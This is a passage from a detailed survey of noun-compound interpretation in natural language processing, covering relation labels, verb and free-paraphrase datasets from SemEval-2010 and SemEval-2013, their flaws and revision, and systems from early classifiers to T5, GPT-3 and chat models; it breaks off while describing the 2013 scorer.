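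A label can also be misleading. Nakov objects to classifying *malaria mosquito* under CAUSE because mosquitoes transmit malaria rather than directly cause it. Many compounds also fit several labels equally well. In Levi's scheme, a *sand dune* both HAS sand and IS sand. Tratz's data labels *business zone* as CONTAINED because the zone contains business, but Shwartz and Dagan point out that business is just as clearly the zone's PURPOSE. They call the choice of relations "somewhat arbitrary", and the variety of inventories supports this. Levi had nine predicates, Beatrice Warren six main relations, Roxana Girju and her colleagues 21, and Vivi Nastase and Stan Szpakowicz 30.

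Prepositions have the same faults, but worse. *Of* can express many relations, while *in*, *on* and *at* can all express location, and no preposition on Lauer's list gives a good paraphrase of *honey bee*. But people agree on prepositions more easily. Tratz and Hovy cite work by Girju and colleagues in which annotators reached a kappa of .80 with Lauer's eight prepositions but only .58 with a list of 35 relations. Some of that agreement is superficial, since two people can both write "of" and mean different things.

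The case for labels is mainly practical. Butnariu, Kim and colleagues list several advantages in *SemEval-2010 Task 9*, even though it was the 2009 plan for a contest that abandoned labels. One label captures what *mountain hut*, *field mouse* and *village feast* have in common, which separate descriptions would hide. Labels do not depend on particular words that may be ambiguous, and they suit standard classification methods. They also make scoring simple and let researchers compare programs that work in different ways, as in the table above.

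Even if the possible relations are endless, as Downing argues, a short list can cover nearly all the compounds people actually write. Tratz and Hovy accept her argument, yet they had to put only 2.3% of their compounds into the categories for fixed expressions and leftovers. Some uses also need no more detail than a label provides. In an example from Shwartz and Waterson, a digital assistant should search a calendar by time to find a *morning meeting* and by participants to find a *group meeting*, so the labels "time" and "participant" are enough. Labels this coarse would not show whether a *headache pill* relieves headaches or causes them.

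### Meaning as a list of verbs

Timothy Finin suggested in 1980 that a specific verb phrase could replace a label, so that *salt water* is water with salt "dissolved in" it. Nakov's weighted lists extend this idea from one verb to many. The list for *malaria mosquito* still includes *cause*, but *carry* and *spread* have higher weights.

Nakov collected such lists for 250 compounds from the appendix of Levi's book. He left out examples with adjectives, such as *electric shock*, and those written as one word, such as *silkworm*. In all, 174 people took part, with about 25 working on each compound, and after cleaning their answers he had 17,821 verbs. Participants could add a preposition to the verb, as in "be from", so the format could express everything that Lauer's prepositions could.

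*Using the Web as an Implicit Training Set* reproduces the instructions to the participants, which included 19 sample paraphrases of *neck vein*. The samples include a vein that "drains" the neck, one that "feeds" it and one that "nourishes" it. These can't all be right, since veins carry blood away from tissue. Both the samples and the request for at least three verbs per compound encouraged people to be inventive. Nakov noticed that some people added bad verbs to reach three, so he published a second version of the data with only the first verb from each person. In the full version, *flu virus* has more than 30 verbs, including "look like" and "happen from". In the shorter one it has five, and *cause* accounts for 17 of the 21 answers.

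The verb lists contain much of the information in Levi's labels. Nakov had a program give each of 214 compounds the label of the other compound with the most similar verb list. The program chose Levi's label 74% of the time, but only 50% of the time when it used verbs and prepositions that another program had gathered from the web. So a verb list is often enough to infer the label, although nobody could produce a list like the one for *malaria mosquito* from a label alone.

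The weights may not measure meaning. They count how many people thought of a verb, which depends on how common the verb is as well as how well it fits. *Transmit* is arguably the most exact verb for what a mosquito does with malaria, yet it came fourth, behind *cause*. The lists also don't distinguish synonyms from verbs that give different interpretations. For *chocolate bar*, "be made of" (16) and "be made from" (10) express the same idea, but for *plastic saw*, *cut* and "be made of" would describe two different saws.

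### Ranking the verbs in SemEval-2010

In 2010 Nakov's proposal became a contest, Task 9 of SemEval, a series of shared tests for language-processing programs. According to the final report by Butnariu, Kim and colleagues (2010), which has the same title as the plan, the organizers collected the data by again asking online workers for verbs, with or without a preposition, to complete phrases like "mosquito that ... malaria". Many workers ignored the instructions, and the organizers had to correct many answers by hand.

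For training, the teams received Nakov's 250 compounds with many more answers than before, from an average of 73 workers per compound. The answers for *flu virus* now included *cause* (38), *spread* (13), *create* (6) and many verbs that only one person had suggested, such as *exacerbate*. The test used 388 other compounds, with about 68 workers and 71 different verbs for each.

The programs did not have to think of any verbs themselves. For each test compound they received the workers' verbs in random order and without the numbers. The list for *chest pain*, for example, included *originate*, "start in", "descend in" and "be in". A program had to give every verb a score, and the organizers compared the resulting order with the order of the workers' counts. Their official measure was Spearman's rank correlation:

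ρ = (n Σxᵢyᵢ − Σxᵢ Σyᵢ) / (√(n Σxᵢ² − (Σxᵢ)²) × √(n Σyᵢ² − (Σyᵢ)²))

Here n is the number of verbs, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the ranks of verb i in the two orders. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A program's final score was its average result over all the test compounds.

Spearman's measure uses only ranks, so it ignores how far apart the counts are. Butnariu and colleagues had decided against it for this reason in their 2009 plan. With four verbs, a program gets 0.8 whether it swaps the top two or the bottom two. Swapping *be* and *look like* for *child actor* is a serious mistake, because 22 people suggested *be* and only 4 suggested *look like*. Swapping *contain* and *be made of* for *chocolate bar* hardly matters, because they had 17 and 16 votes. Spearman's measure penalizes both swaps equally if the lists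 are the same length. It also gives a lot of weight to the tail. Of the 18 verbs for *child actor*, 15 had a single vote, and one more person could have moved any of them up several places.

The final report also gives Pearson's correlation and cosine similarity, which do take account of the size of the counts. Five teams entered seven systems.

| System | Spearman | Pearson | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
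| UVT-MEPHISTO | 0.450 | 0.411 | 0.635 |
| UCD-PN | 0.441 | 0.361 | 0.669 |
| UCD-GOGGLE-III | 0.432 | 0.395 | 0.652 |
| *Baseline* | 0.425 | 0.344 | 0.524 |
| UCD-GOGGLE-II | 0.418 | 0.375 | 0.660 |
| UCD-GOGGLE-I | 0.380 | 0.252 | 0.629 |
| UCAM | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.374 |
| NC-INTERP | 0.186 | 0.070 | 0.466 |

The baseline ranks verbs in the same order for every test compound, by the total number of times people used each verb in the training set. A common verb therefore ranks above a rare one whether the compound is *chest pain* or *apple pie*. The baseline looked strongest on the official measure, where only three systems beat it and the winner did so by just 0.025. Four systems beat it on Pearson's correlation and five on cosine similarity, by larger margins.

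*UvT* (Wubben, 2010) describes the winning system, which took the verbs for a compound two at a time and used web counts, WordNet and the training data to decide which should rank higher. It then combined these decisions into one ranking. UCD-PN came within 0.009 of its score with a much simpler method, which estimated how likely a verb was to appear in a list given the other verbs in that list. If people have suggested "be made from" and "be composed of" for a compound, "be made of" is probably a good paraphrase too, and one can tell this without knowing the compound.

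That works only because the test supplied the verbs. Dozens of people had already interpreted each compound, and the verbs they suggested showed roughly what it meant. Butnariu and colleagues acknowledged this in the final report and did not expect the method to do as well if systems had to choose from all possible verbs. The two lowest-ranked systems, UCAM and NC-INTERP, were among those that looked for the nouns and verbs together in text, but many of the combinations they needed were too rare. Textual evidence still helped somewhat, since averaging the top two systems' predictions raised the Spearman score to 0.472, higher than either alone.

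It is unclear how good a score of 0.450 or 0.472 is, because the organizers did not report how well one group of people's ranking would predict another's. When a few dozen people rank a list, the order is stable at the top but fairly random below it, so even a perfect judge of compounds would have scored less than 1.

The format also restricted what people could answer. A single verb between the nouns turns *caffeine headache* into "headache that is caused by caffeine", when the cause is actually a lack of caffeine. For the next contest, in 2013, Hendrickx and colleagues let people use any words between and around the nouns, and required the systems to write their own paraphrases.

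## The free-paraphrase dataset and its repair

The compounds for the 2013 contest, SemEval-2013 Task 4, came from a collection that one of its organizers, Diarmuid Ó Séaghdha, had made to test a new set of relation labels. Ó Séaghdha's 2007 paper *Designing and Evaluating a Semantic Annotation Scheme for Compound Nouns* describes how a program searched the written part of the British National Corpus for pairs of adjacent common nouns with no third beside them. The program found 430,555 different pairs, and Ó Séaghdha drew 2,000 at random. About a fifth of these were not two-noun compounds. *Tennis club*, for instance, may come from *real tennis club*, a club for the old game of real tennis.

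Hendrickx and colleagues took 174 compounds from this collection for training and 181 for testing. Because the compounds come from ordinary text, they are less tidy than the examples in linguistics books. *SFS-TUE* (Versley, 2013), which describes one of the competing systems, mentions *wine bar* and *divorce rate* among the training compounds, but also *deadweight burden*, *accounting treatment* and *truth value*, which even a logician might struggle to paraphrase using the words *truth* and *value*.

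### Two cents a paraphrase

Hendrickx and colleagues collected the paraphrases through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They paid workers ten cents per compound and asked for five paraphrases of each. The work went slowly, so they recruited four more people to follow the same instructions. Three of them completed the whole test set and, at five paraphrases per compound, could have written up to 28% of the test answers.

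Each paraphrase had to include both nouns, singular or plural, with at least one word linking them. Workers could add words before or after, as long as the result was still a noun phrase with the same head. They could not replace a noun with a related word, so "work that engineers do" would not count as a paraphrase of *engineering work*, although it is a natural way to explain the compound.

Within these limits, people's answers varied. For *work area*, most differed only in wording or detail. The shortest were "area for work" and "area of work", and slightly fuller ones included "area where work is done" and "area where work is performed". But some workers pictured a particular place. "An area where construction work is carried out" suggests a building site, while "office area assigned as a work space" is indoors.

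At least two organizers checked the form of every paraphrase and removed those that broke the rules. They also corrected obvious typos and merged identical answers. They did not require the meaning to be right, so well-formed but wrong paraphrases stayed in the data. They then ranked the paraphrases of each compound by how many people had written them. The most popular paraphrase got rank 0, the next got rank 1, and all those that only one person had written shared last place.

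| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 174 | 181 |
| Answers | 6,069 | 9,706 |
| Distinct paraphrases | 4,255 | 8,216 |
| Answers per compound, average | 34.9 | 53.6 |
| Answers per compound, fewest and most | 1 and 287 | 24 and 99 |

Coil and Shwartz later counted 4,256 and 8,190 distinct paraphrases in the same data, a difference too small to matter.

At five answers per person, an average of about 7 people paraphrased each training compound and 11 each test compound, compared with about 70 in the 2010 contest. With so few people, the popularity ranking is based on little data. The test set has 9,706 answers and 8,216 distinct paraphrases, so at most 1,490 paraphrases can have occurred more than once. At least 6,726 of the distinct paraphrases (82%) came from one person each. For the average test compound, at least 37 of the 45 paraphrases therefore tie for last place.

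The lists are also far from complete. The standard Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next answer will be new as the share of answers so far that have occurred only once, which is at least 69% for the test set. Many of the new answers would differ from old ones only in a word like *the*, which the contest's scorer ignores, but others would express an idea that nobody had given before.

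Shwartz and Dagan saw the effect of these gaps in 2018. For each of ten compounds, they examined their own model's ten highest-ranked answers that matched no reference paraphrase. They judged 44% of these to be valid paraphrases that the workers hadn't suggested, such as "discussion by group". Another 15% were valid but slightly too specific, and 5% were valid but barely grammatical. Nearly two thirds of the apparent errors were more or less acceptable, though the exact share is uncertain because the sample was small and Shwartz and Dagan were judging their own model. The reference lists also included "holding done in the case of a share", which obeys the rules of form but would puzzle most readers.

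### Rubber and robbers

Ten years after the contest, Coil and Shwartz went through the whole dataset by hand and found 32 compounds in both the training set and the test set, nearly 18% of the test set. A system could have copied the answers for these. Versley's system, for example, began by looking for the most similar compounds in the training data. For a repeated compound, the most similar would have been the compound itself, listed with the paraphrases people had written for it. Coil and Shwartz removed all 32 from the test set.

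They also found many wrong paraphrases. One worker explained *rubber glove* as "gloves has been made to get away from rubber", perhaps having misread *rubber* as *robber*. Others added opinions or assumptions, such as "reduction of tax hurts the economy" for *tax reduction* and "work done by men in the field of engineering" for *engineering work*. The tax answer is also a complete sentence rather than a noun phrase, so the organizers' check had missed some errors of form as well as meaning.

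Some of these mistakes probably came from workers with limited English. Coil and Shwartz point out that in 2013 Mechanical Turk had no way to select native speakers, and that it takes good English to write a paraphrase that does more than insert a preposition.

Coil and Shwartz dropped 14 training compounds and 11 test compounds because none of their paraphrases was correct. This is less surprising for the training set, where at least one compound had only a single paraphrase, than for the test set, where every compound had at least 21 distinct paraphrases. Perhaps the workers did not know what those 11 test compounds meant. Some of the compounds may also have been impossible to explain in the required form, as *ladyfinger* would be, or may have had only generic paraphrases, which Coil and Shwartz also rejected.

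### The case against "drawing of chalk"

Coil and Shwartz deleted generic paraphrases, which they call "catch-all." These were prepositional paraphrases like "drawing of chalk" and those with all-purpose links such as *based on*, *involving*, *associated with* and *coming from*. Such paraphrases can be correct, but they leave the relation between the nouns vague. "Drawing of chalk" could mean a drawing made with chalk or a picture of a piece of chalk.

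They blame the payment scheme. A worker who skipped a compound earned nothing, so anyone unsure of the meaning had a reason to submit a phrase that fits almost anything. Asking for five paraphrases probably made this worse. A person who has written two good explanations of *work area* still needs three more, and Nakov had seen people add bad verbs just to reach a minimum of three.

But money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hendrickx and colleagues mention laziness and time pressure as possible reasons for short answers, but add that short paraphrases are often very appropriate. *IIITH* (Surtani, Batra and colleagues, 2013), which describes another of the competing systems, quotes an observation by Paul Nulty and Fintan Costello, whose UCD-PN system came second in the 2010 contest. Nulty and Costello noticed that people use general, "semantically light" paraphrases more often than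 detailed ones. Versley's count of patterns in the training data fits their observation. The most common pattern was that of "bar of wine", with 159 instances, followed by that of "bar for wine", with 114.

Ranking paraphrases by popularity then made the generic ones even more prominent. Two people are much more likely to write the same three-word phrase than the same ten-word phrase, so short paraphrases get more votes than detailed ones, which rarely get more than one. For *access road*, "road for access" ranked above the more informative "road that provides access".

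For some compounds, however, a generic pattern gives the best paraphrase, as "rate of divorce" does for *divorce rate*. "Drawing of chalk" is ambiguous because it could mean a drawing that depicts chalk, but "rate of divorce" has no such second reading. If Coil and Shwartz deleted the pattern everywhere, they lost good paraphrases along with empty ones.

Coil and Shwartz wanted an answer key for testing whether a machine can state the relation between the nouns. The deletion is defensible for that purpose, because a program could produce the deleted phrases by putting *of* or *for* between any two nouns. But those phrases were among people's most common answers, so the revised lists are no longer a fair sample of how people interpret compounds.

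### Half the answers are new

Coil and Shwartz then added paraphrases, partly to give models more to learn from. They used WordNet to replace verbs with synonyms and judged each result by hand. They also recombined existing paraphrases. For example, *steam train* already had "train powered by steam" and "train that operates using steam", so they added "train operated by steam" and "train that is powered using steam". Finally, they set aside about a fifth of the remaining test compounds as a development set, which researchers use to adjust a system before testing it.

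| | Training | Development and test |
|---|---|---|
| Original compounds | 174 | 181 |
| Removed because also in training | – | 32 |
| Removed for lack of a correct paraphrase | 14 | 11 |
| **Remaining compounds** | **160** | **138 (28 + 110)** |
| Original paraphrases | 4,256 | 8,190 |
| Paraphrases removed | 1,960 | 5,066 |
| Paraphrases added | 3,145 | 3,115 |
| **Final paraphrases** | **5,441** | **6,289 (1,469 + 4,820)** |

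The training figures add up exactly, but the final total for development and test is 50 higher than the total calculated from the removals and additions. The discrepancy makes no practical difference.

Coil and Shwartz kept only 38% of the original test paraphrases. They deleted many of the others by removing whole compounds. If the 43 discarded compounds had the average number of paraphrases, they account for about 1,950 of the 5,066 deletions. That leaves about 3,100 deletions among the 138 remaining compounds, or about half of their original paraphrases. Coil and Shwartz do not say how many of these were wrong and how many were merely generic, so the total is weak evidence of how often the workers misunderstood a compound.

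The additions, which no worker wrote, make up about half of the revised development and test paraphrases and 58% of the training ones. They make a system less likely to lose credit for choosing *operated* where the workers chose *powered*, but they mostly repeat existing ideas in different words. Swapping verbs would never have produced "discussion by group", because it has no verb. Coil and Shwartz don't report how often two reviewers agreed about which paraphrases to keep or add. People disagree about compounds so much that another pair of careful reviewers would probably have produced a somewhat different list.

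The added paraphrases have no votes, so they cannot be ranked by popularity. Coil and Shwartz saw little value in that ranking anyway, because some of the most informative paraphrases were each proposed by only one person.

### 110 compounds without their sentences

The revised test set has only 110 compounds, so a difference of two or three points between systems could easily be luck. A system that can correctly interpret 90% of all compounds of this kind would, nineteen times out of twenty, score between about 84% and 96% on a random sample of 110. The 4,820 reference paraphrases do not reduce this uncertainty, because they all belong to the same 110 compounds.

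Even after the repeated compounds were removed, the training and test sets still shared individual words. *Computer industry* and *computer study* were in the original training set, and *computer format* is in the revised test set. A program trained on these data could still learn what *computer* usually contributes to a compound. Coil and Shwartz built a separate set of rare compounds to test how well a model handles unfamiliar ones.

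Both versions of the dataset are only in English. Coil and Shwartz expect their methods to be easy to adapt to other languages with noun compounds. In German, Dutch, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, however, people write a compound as one word, so a program would first have to split it into its nouns.

Like the original, the revision also left out the context. Versley notes that the workers saw each compound on its own, whereas Ó Séaghdha's annotators had seen it in the sentence it came from. Ó Séaghdha regards these as two distinct tasks. People who see only the compound have to rely on its most common meaning, if it has one, but in a sentence even an unlikely meaning can be right, and a *fish knife* may be a knife that looks like a fish. In Ó Séaghdha's data, *pearl brooch* came from *mother of pearl brooch*, so anyone who saw only the two nouns would have named the wrong material.

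Adding the sentences would not remove all disagreement. Ó Séaghdha and a second annotator labelled 500 items in context and disagreed on 169, but they differed about what the compound referred to in only about 17 of those. For example, one thought a *peat boy* was a boy buried in peat, and the other thought he was a boy who worked with peat or sold it.

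## How systems produce paraphrases

The three teams in the 2013 contest had 174 training compounds, each with the paraphrases people had written for it. Their systems had to produce a ranked list of paraphrases for each test compound, using this data and large collections of text. The systems all took phrases that people had already written, replaced the nouns, and sometimes recombined the parts, rather than composing phrases freely.

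### Learning from 174 compounds

Van de Cruys, Afantenos and Muller (2013), in *MELODI*, treated paraphrasing as a labelling task with an unusually long list of labels. They replaced the nouns in the training paraphrases with placeholders, so that "company in textile industry" became "H in M industry", where H is the head and M the modifier. The system could choose only from the 285 patterns that occurred at least twice. By their rough estimate, these covered a quarter of the patterns in the test data, including the most common ones.

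To choose among the patterns, the system used the contexts in which each noun occurs on the web. Every noun had a list of 2,000 numbers, one for each of 2,000 common words. Each number measured how much more often than chance that word appeared within five words of the noun. The system then multiplied the two nouns' lists, number by number:

pᵢ = uᵢvᵢ

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the two nouns' values for context word i. A context word counts only if it is associated with both nouns, as *drink* presumably is with *wine* and *bar*. A classifier trained on the 174 compounds then estimated each pattern's probability from the resulting list, and the system returned every pattern above 0.01.

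This method combines the two nouns but ignores their order. *Dog house* and *house dog* get the same numbers and therefore the same patterns, so a system that paraphrases *dog house* as "house for dog" must also paraphrase *house dog* as "dog for house". The team also entered a version that used only the head noun's numbers, which gives *olive oil* and *baby oil* the same patterns. Hendrickx and colleagues describe the whole system as using only the head noun, but the team's main entry used both nouns. Van de Cruys and colleagues found no substantial difference between the two versions, so the modifier seems to have contributed little.

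Versley's system, SFS, looked for similar compounds in the training data and adapted their paraphrases. It measured how similar two compounds were by comparing their modifiers and their heads in WordNet:

similarity = min(m, h) + 0.1 × (m + h)

where m is the similarity of the two modifiers and h that of the two heads. Because of the minimum, both nouns have to be fairly similar. If m is 0.9 and h is 0.1, the result is only 0.2, but if both are 0.5, it is 0.6.

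The system split the paraphrases of the most similar compounds into patterns and fillers. From "bar that serves wine", for example, it took the pattern "H that (verb) M" and the filler *serve*. It could then put any filler into any pattern that needed a word of that type, which let it produce phrases nobody had written, including wrong ones. Versley points out that a *liquor store* sells liquor, as a wine bar sells wine, but doesn't serve it. A system that borrowed from *wine bar* would produce both the correct paraphrase with *sell* and the wrong one with *serve*.

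A ranking step scored up to 512 candidates and kept at most 60. It used a simple language model that predicted each word from the three before it, records of which verbs go with which subjects and objects in news text, and weights learned from the training data. "Store that serves liquor" should get a low score because writers seldom say that stores serve things. The system thus had some knowledge of what stores do, but only as a record of which words occur together.

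With so few training compounds, the most similar one was often not similar. The closest match for *wine bar* was *computer industry*, and for *obstacle course* it was *work area*. *Wine bar* and *obstacle course* were among the compounds with the worst results in Versley's trials on the training data. *Truth value* was among the best, although its closest match was *accounting treatment*. This is likely because "H of M" and similar patterns suit many abstract nouns, so the system could paraphrase them well without a similar compound.

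IIITH, the system by Surtani and colleagues, first searched for the compound's two nouns. Its main source was a Google collection of word sequences, up to five words long, that occur more than 40 times on the web. For *amateur championship*, the search found "championship conducted for the amateurs". It found prepositions easily but few verbs, so the system used two methods to predict more verbs.

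If the search had found enough verbs (the threshold was three), the system scored every other verb *a* with this formula:

score(a) = Σ P(a | b) × P(b)

The sum covers each verb *b* that the search found. P(b) is the relative frequency of *b* with this compound, and P(a | b) is the probability, estimated from the training data, that a compound paraphrased with *b* is also paraphrased with *a*. The UCD-PN system had used a similar idea in 2010. Once the search has found some verbs, the formula can add related ones without any information about the nouns.

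For the other 38% of compounds, the system used prepositions to predict the relation, then chose verbs that often express it. *Garden party* occurs with *in* and *at*, which suggest a location, and *held* is a common verb for locations. The system also checked whether each verb occurred in text with the head alone and with the modifier alone. It predicted the relation correctly less than half the time, so it also took some verbs from its second choice of relation. Even a correct prediction gives only verbs typical of a whole class of compounds, which can produce *party held in a garden* but not a more specific paraphrase.

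### Parsley cake

A search for both nouns finds nothing if they never occur together. Shwartz and Dagan designed their 2018 model for this case and gave the example of *parsley cake*. Someone who has never come across one can still work out that it is a cake made of parsley.

They began with 19,491 known compounds and searched the same Google collection for phrases that linked each pair of nouns. After removing adjectives and other extras, they stored the phrases as 136,609 triples of head, template and modifier. "Cake made of sweet apples" became *cake*, *made of*, *apple*. Short phrases are much more common than long ones, so they weighted each triple by its frequency among phrases of the same length. Otherwise "cake of apples" would have counted for far more than "cake made of apples".

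They then trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting many numerical weights, to predict any missing member of a triple from the other two:

- Given *cake* and *apple*, it had to predict *made of*.
- Given *cake made of*, it had to predict *apple*.
- Given *made of apple*, it had to predict *cake*.

The network started with an embedding for each word, learned earlier from other text. It read the triple forwards and backwards and computed a list of numbers, v, for the gap. To predict a template, it then calculated

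p̂ = softmax(Wv)

W is a table of learned weights that gives every template in the training data a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusted the network's weights to make the correct answer more likely.

Predicting the nouns as well as the templates helped the network learn which templates mean similar things. For example, "H involved in M" and "H in M industry" both occur with *company* and *insurance*, so the network learned to represent them similarly.

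Suppose that *parsley* and *cake* never occur together in the training data. The network can still connect them in four steps:

1. The embedding of *parsley* is similar to those of other foods.
2. Triples such as *cake*, *made of*, *apple* have taught the network which templates link cakes to foods.
3. Triples that link *parsley* to other dishes have taught it that parsley can be an ingredient.
4. The numbers for the gap between *cake* and *parsley* are therefore close to those for the gap between *cake* and *apple*, and "made of" gets a high probability.

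Shwartz and Dagan report that their model produced "system to provide welfare" for *welfare system*, which was not in the training data. For *software company*, it produced "company in software industry", though it had seen only a *firm* in the software industry and companies in other industries. When they looked up the triples directly, they found paraphrases for 61 of the 181 test compounds from 2013, while the trained model had answers for all 181.

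The model uses both nouns, since a template has to suit each of them. But it can only choose templates from its training data, and these are at most a few words long. Shwartz and Dagan contrast parsley cake with *resignation cake*, a cake eaten to celebrate quitting an unpleasant job. The model might rule out "made of", because resignations are not like foods, and use "eaten on" from *birthday cake* instead. Its paraphrase could not include the celebration or the unpleasant job unless a template already contained them.

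The network's ranking of templates reflected text on the web, while the contest rewarded systems for matching people's preferences. Shwartz and Dagan therefore reranked the 250 most likely templates for each compound. A classifier trained on the contest's human rankings compared templates in pairs and predicted which one people would prefer. Its features were the template's number of words, types of word and prepositions, whether it ended with the modifier, and the network's confidence in it. Reranking added information about the kinds of phrase people tend to write, but not about the things the compounds name, such as cakes or parsley. The final score combined the new ranking with the network's original score, and the system dropped paraphrases that scored too low.

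Some of the model's errors came from its source text. It explained *baby oil* as "oil from baby", probably because the web contains sentences about rinsing the oil from a baby's head. The five-word limit cut off the end of the sentence and left a phrase that looked like a paraphrase. The model also confused things that belong to the same topic. When it had to predict what could come before "to treat cataract", its top answers included *surgery* and *drug*, but also *patient*.

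Other errors came from compounds whose meaning does not follow from their parts. The model took *monkey business* to be a business that buys or raises monkeys, which is a sensible reading for anyone who doesn't know the idiom. Its paraphrase of *diamond wedding* as "wedding made of diamond" is worse, since weddings aren't made of materials. Shwartz and Dagan suggest that in such cases the model relied so heavily on one noun that it ignored the other. So that the model would not have to invent a relation, they had trained it on random pairs of nouns with the template "H is unrelated to M". It used this template for a few compounds, including *application form* and *head teacher*, whose nouns are clearly related.

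### Filling a gap without training on compounds

Ponkiya, Murthy and colleagues (2020), in *Looking inside Noun Compounds*, paraphrased compounds using language models that had already learned to fill gaps in ordinary text. They did no further training and only had to write a phrase in which the missing words would state the relation between the nouns.

To choose prepositions, the system used BERT and RoBERTa, which predict a single word for each gap. Given "juice ... apple", BERT assigned a probability of 19.6% to *of*, 1.4% to *from* and 1.0% to *and*. The system then chose the most likely of Lauer's eight prepositions, ignoring all other words. Its answer, *of*, is acceptable for *apple juice*, but *of* is also the most common link between two English nouns, so the model might favour it regardless of what the nouns mean.

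Ponkiya and colleagues also tried wordings that included the compound, such as "apple juice means juice ... apple" and "a apple juice is a juice ... the apple". They added the articles because the models sometimes treated a noun as a verb. In the gap between *protest* and *student*, one model's top prediction was the ending *-ing*, as in "protesting student". But the articles also made some correct answers wrong. For 22 of 230 test compounds, including *takeover plan* and *merger agreement*, BERT predicted the correct *of* without the articles and *for* with them. "Plan for a takeover" is a reasonable paraphrase, so some of these errors may come from accepting only one preposition as correct. Even so, a change in wording was enough to change the model's answer.

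Longer paraphrases needed a model that could fill one gap with several words. Ponkiya and colleagues used T5, with a template that contained the compound itself: "A club house is a house ... the club." They had T5 complete the sentence many times and counted how often it gave each answer. In their example with ten completions, three were "for", three were "of", two were "owned by", one was "that belongs to" and one was "in". The system ranked the paraphrases by these counts, much as the contest organizers had ranked people's answers by popularity.

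T5 could draw on anything it had learned from its original training text. This might include facts about clubs and houses, but also a definition of *club house*, which the template made it easy to repeat. It could also have done well with less knowledge. *Of* and *for* fit most compounds, and many things that people use are "owned by" someone, so none of the answers in the example shows that the model knew what a club house is for.

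The template ruled out some good answers. Because the new words had to go between the nouns, the system could not produce "corporate policy on pay", one of the reference paraphrases for *pay policy*. It also could not explain *ladyfinger*, because the template works only for compounds that name a kind of their head.

The system's answers for *pay policy* included "policy governing pay" and "policy covering pay", which are as good as most human answers. They also included "policy used to pay pay", which seems to come from the common phrase "used to pay" rather than from anything policies do. "Policy defines pay" makes sense but is a sentence, not a noun phrase. The system relied only on counts and had no step that checked for errors like these.

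### One model trained, the other given ten examples

In 2023, Coil and Shwartz compared two ways of using a language model, one with training on compounds and one without. For the first, they trained a larger version of T5 on their revised dataset, going through the data four times. Each training example paired a compound with one of its paraphrases, and the average compound had 34 different paraphrases. The trained model no longer needed a template with a gap, because it had learned to produce the whole paraphrase from the compound alone.

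GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) got no such training. Coil and Shwartz gave it a few-shot prompt with ten randomly chosen training compounds, each presented as a question about its meaning with one of its paraphrases as the answer. The prompt ended with the same question about the test compound, with the answer left blank. Ten examples are enough to show the kind of answer wanted, but they provide almost no information about other compounds. Nearly all the information GPT-3 had about the test compounds must have come from its original training.

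Both models built their answers by choosing words at random according to their probabilities, so they could produce many paraphrases of the same compound. Coil and Shwartz restricted T5 to its more likely words but let GPT-3 choose from its full range. They print these examples:

| Compound | T5 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| *access road* | road for access | road that provides access |
| *computer format* | format used in computers | the way in which a computer organizes data |
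| *reflex action* | action performed to perform reflexes | a sudden, involuntary response to a stimulus |
| *grief process* | process that a grief sufferer experiences | process of grieving or mourning |

T5 learned the form of the reference paraphrases very well. All four of its answers start with the head and mention the modifier later. This form makes an acceptable answer easy to produce, since "format used in computers" requires little more than knowing that people use things in computers. It can also hide a lack of content. "Action performed to perform reflexes" follows the form but explains nothing, and people do not perform reflexes on purpose. "Road for access" is the kind of generic paraphrase that Coil and Shwartz had tried to remove from the training data.

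GPT-3 followed the form less closely. Its explanation of *reflex action* contains neither *reflex* nor *action*, so it would have broken the rules of the 2013 contest, but it is much better than T5's. It also reads like a dictionary entry, which GPT-3 may have learned without combining the two nouns. GPT-3 may have learned its explanation of *computer format* the same way, although that compound is less likely to have a dictionary entry.

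GPT-3's errors on unfamiliar compounds look different. One of its answers for *chocolate crocodile* described a large, aggressive reptile from Africa, which is fluent and accurate about crocodiles but leaves out the chocolate. Coil and Shwartz compare this to a student who can't answer the question and writes down everything they remember about the topic. Li and colleagues found the reverse problem with *banana table*, which GPT-3 defined as a kind of banana rather than a kind of table. In both cases one noun determined most of the answer, as *diamond* had in "wedding made of diamond". GPT-3's output was partly random, so one bad answer does not show that it couldn't produce a good one.

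### Asking a chat model

Later models can follow instructions, so researchers can ask what a compound means without supplying a template or solved examples. *ChatGPT, what is a 'Glasanwalt'?* describes an experiment of this kind, in which the chat model GPT-4o had to suggest plausible meanings for invented German compounds. The compound in the title joins the words for *glass* and *lawyer*. Each noun in the experiment had a typical pattern of interpretation.

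GPT-4o did very well. Its paraphrases clearly tended to follow the patterns typical of the two nouns, and somewhat favoured the head's. For example, *glass* before a noun usually means "made of glass", while the word before *lawyer* usually names a field or a client. Following the head's pattern, a *glass lawyer* might therefore be a lawyer who handles cases about glass, while the modifier's pattern would give a lawyer made of glass. The head-based reading is sensible here, and it still uses the modifier, since glass has a role in the lawyer's work. But a model could produce it by putting any modifier into the usual pattern for *lawyer*, without checking whether the result made sense.

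Researchers can also prompt a language model for a relation instead of a paraphrase. In *Large Language Models Put to the Test on Chinese Noun Compounds*, Qiu, Chersoni and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions of relations such as CAUSE, HAVE and FOR and had them rank the relations for 1,514 Chinese compounds. The models included the chat models Qwen-plus, DeepSeek-chat and GPT-4o-mini, which were not the newest at the time; Qiu and colleagues note that they had no time to test GPT-5. The classifiers of the 2010s needed thousands of labelled compounds for the same task.

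A chat model given an instruction is not limited to the answers a template allows. It can put words before the head, replace a noun with a related word, or explain that a *plastic saw* might be either of two things. An examiner can also ask it not to answer with a bare preposition, the easiest way to give an acceptable paraphrase.

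## How free paraphrases are scored

A free paraphrase can be correct without matching anything in the answer key, so scoring needs a rule for near matches. For the 2013 contest, Hendrickx and colleagues wrote a scoring program that compared each system's list of paraphrases with the ranked list people had written. Other researchers were still using it in 2020. In 2023 Coil and Shwartz replaced it with standard measures of text similarity and a panel of human judges. Of two models they compared, one scored higher on the similarity measures, but the judges preferred the other.

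### Matching words and phrases

The scorer first removes determiners, such as *a* and *the*, and then compares the remaining words. Two identical words score 1. Two different words score nothing unless they begin with the same three or more letters, in which case

word match = (2 × shared opening letters / total letters in both words)²

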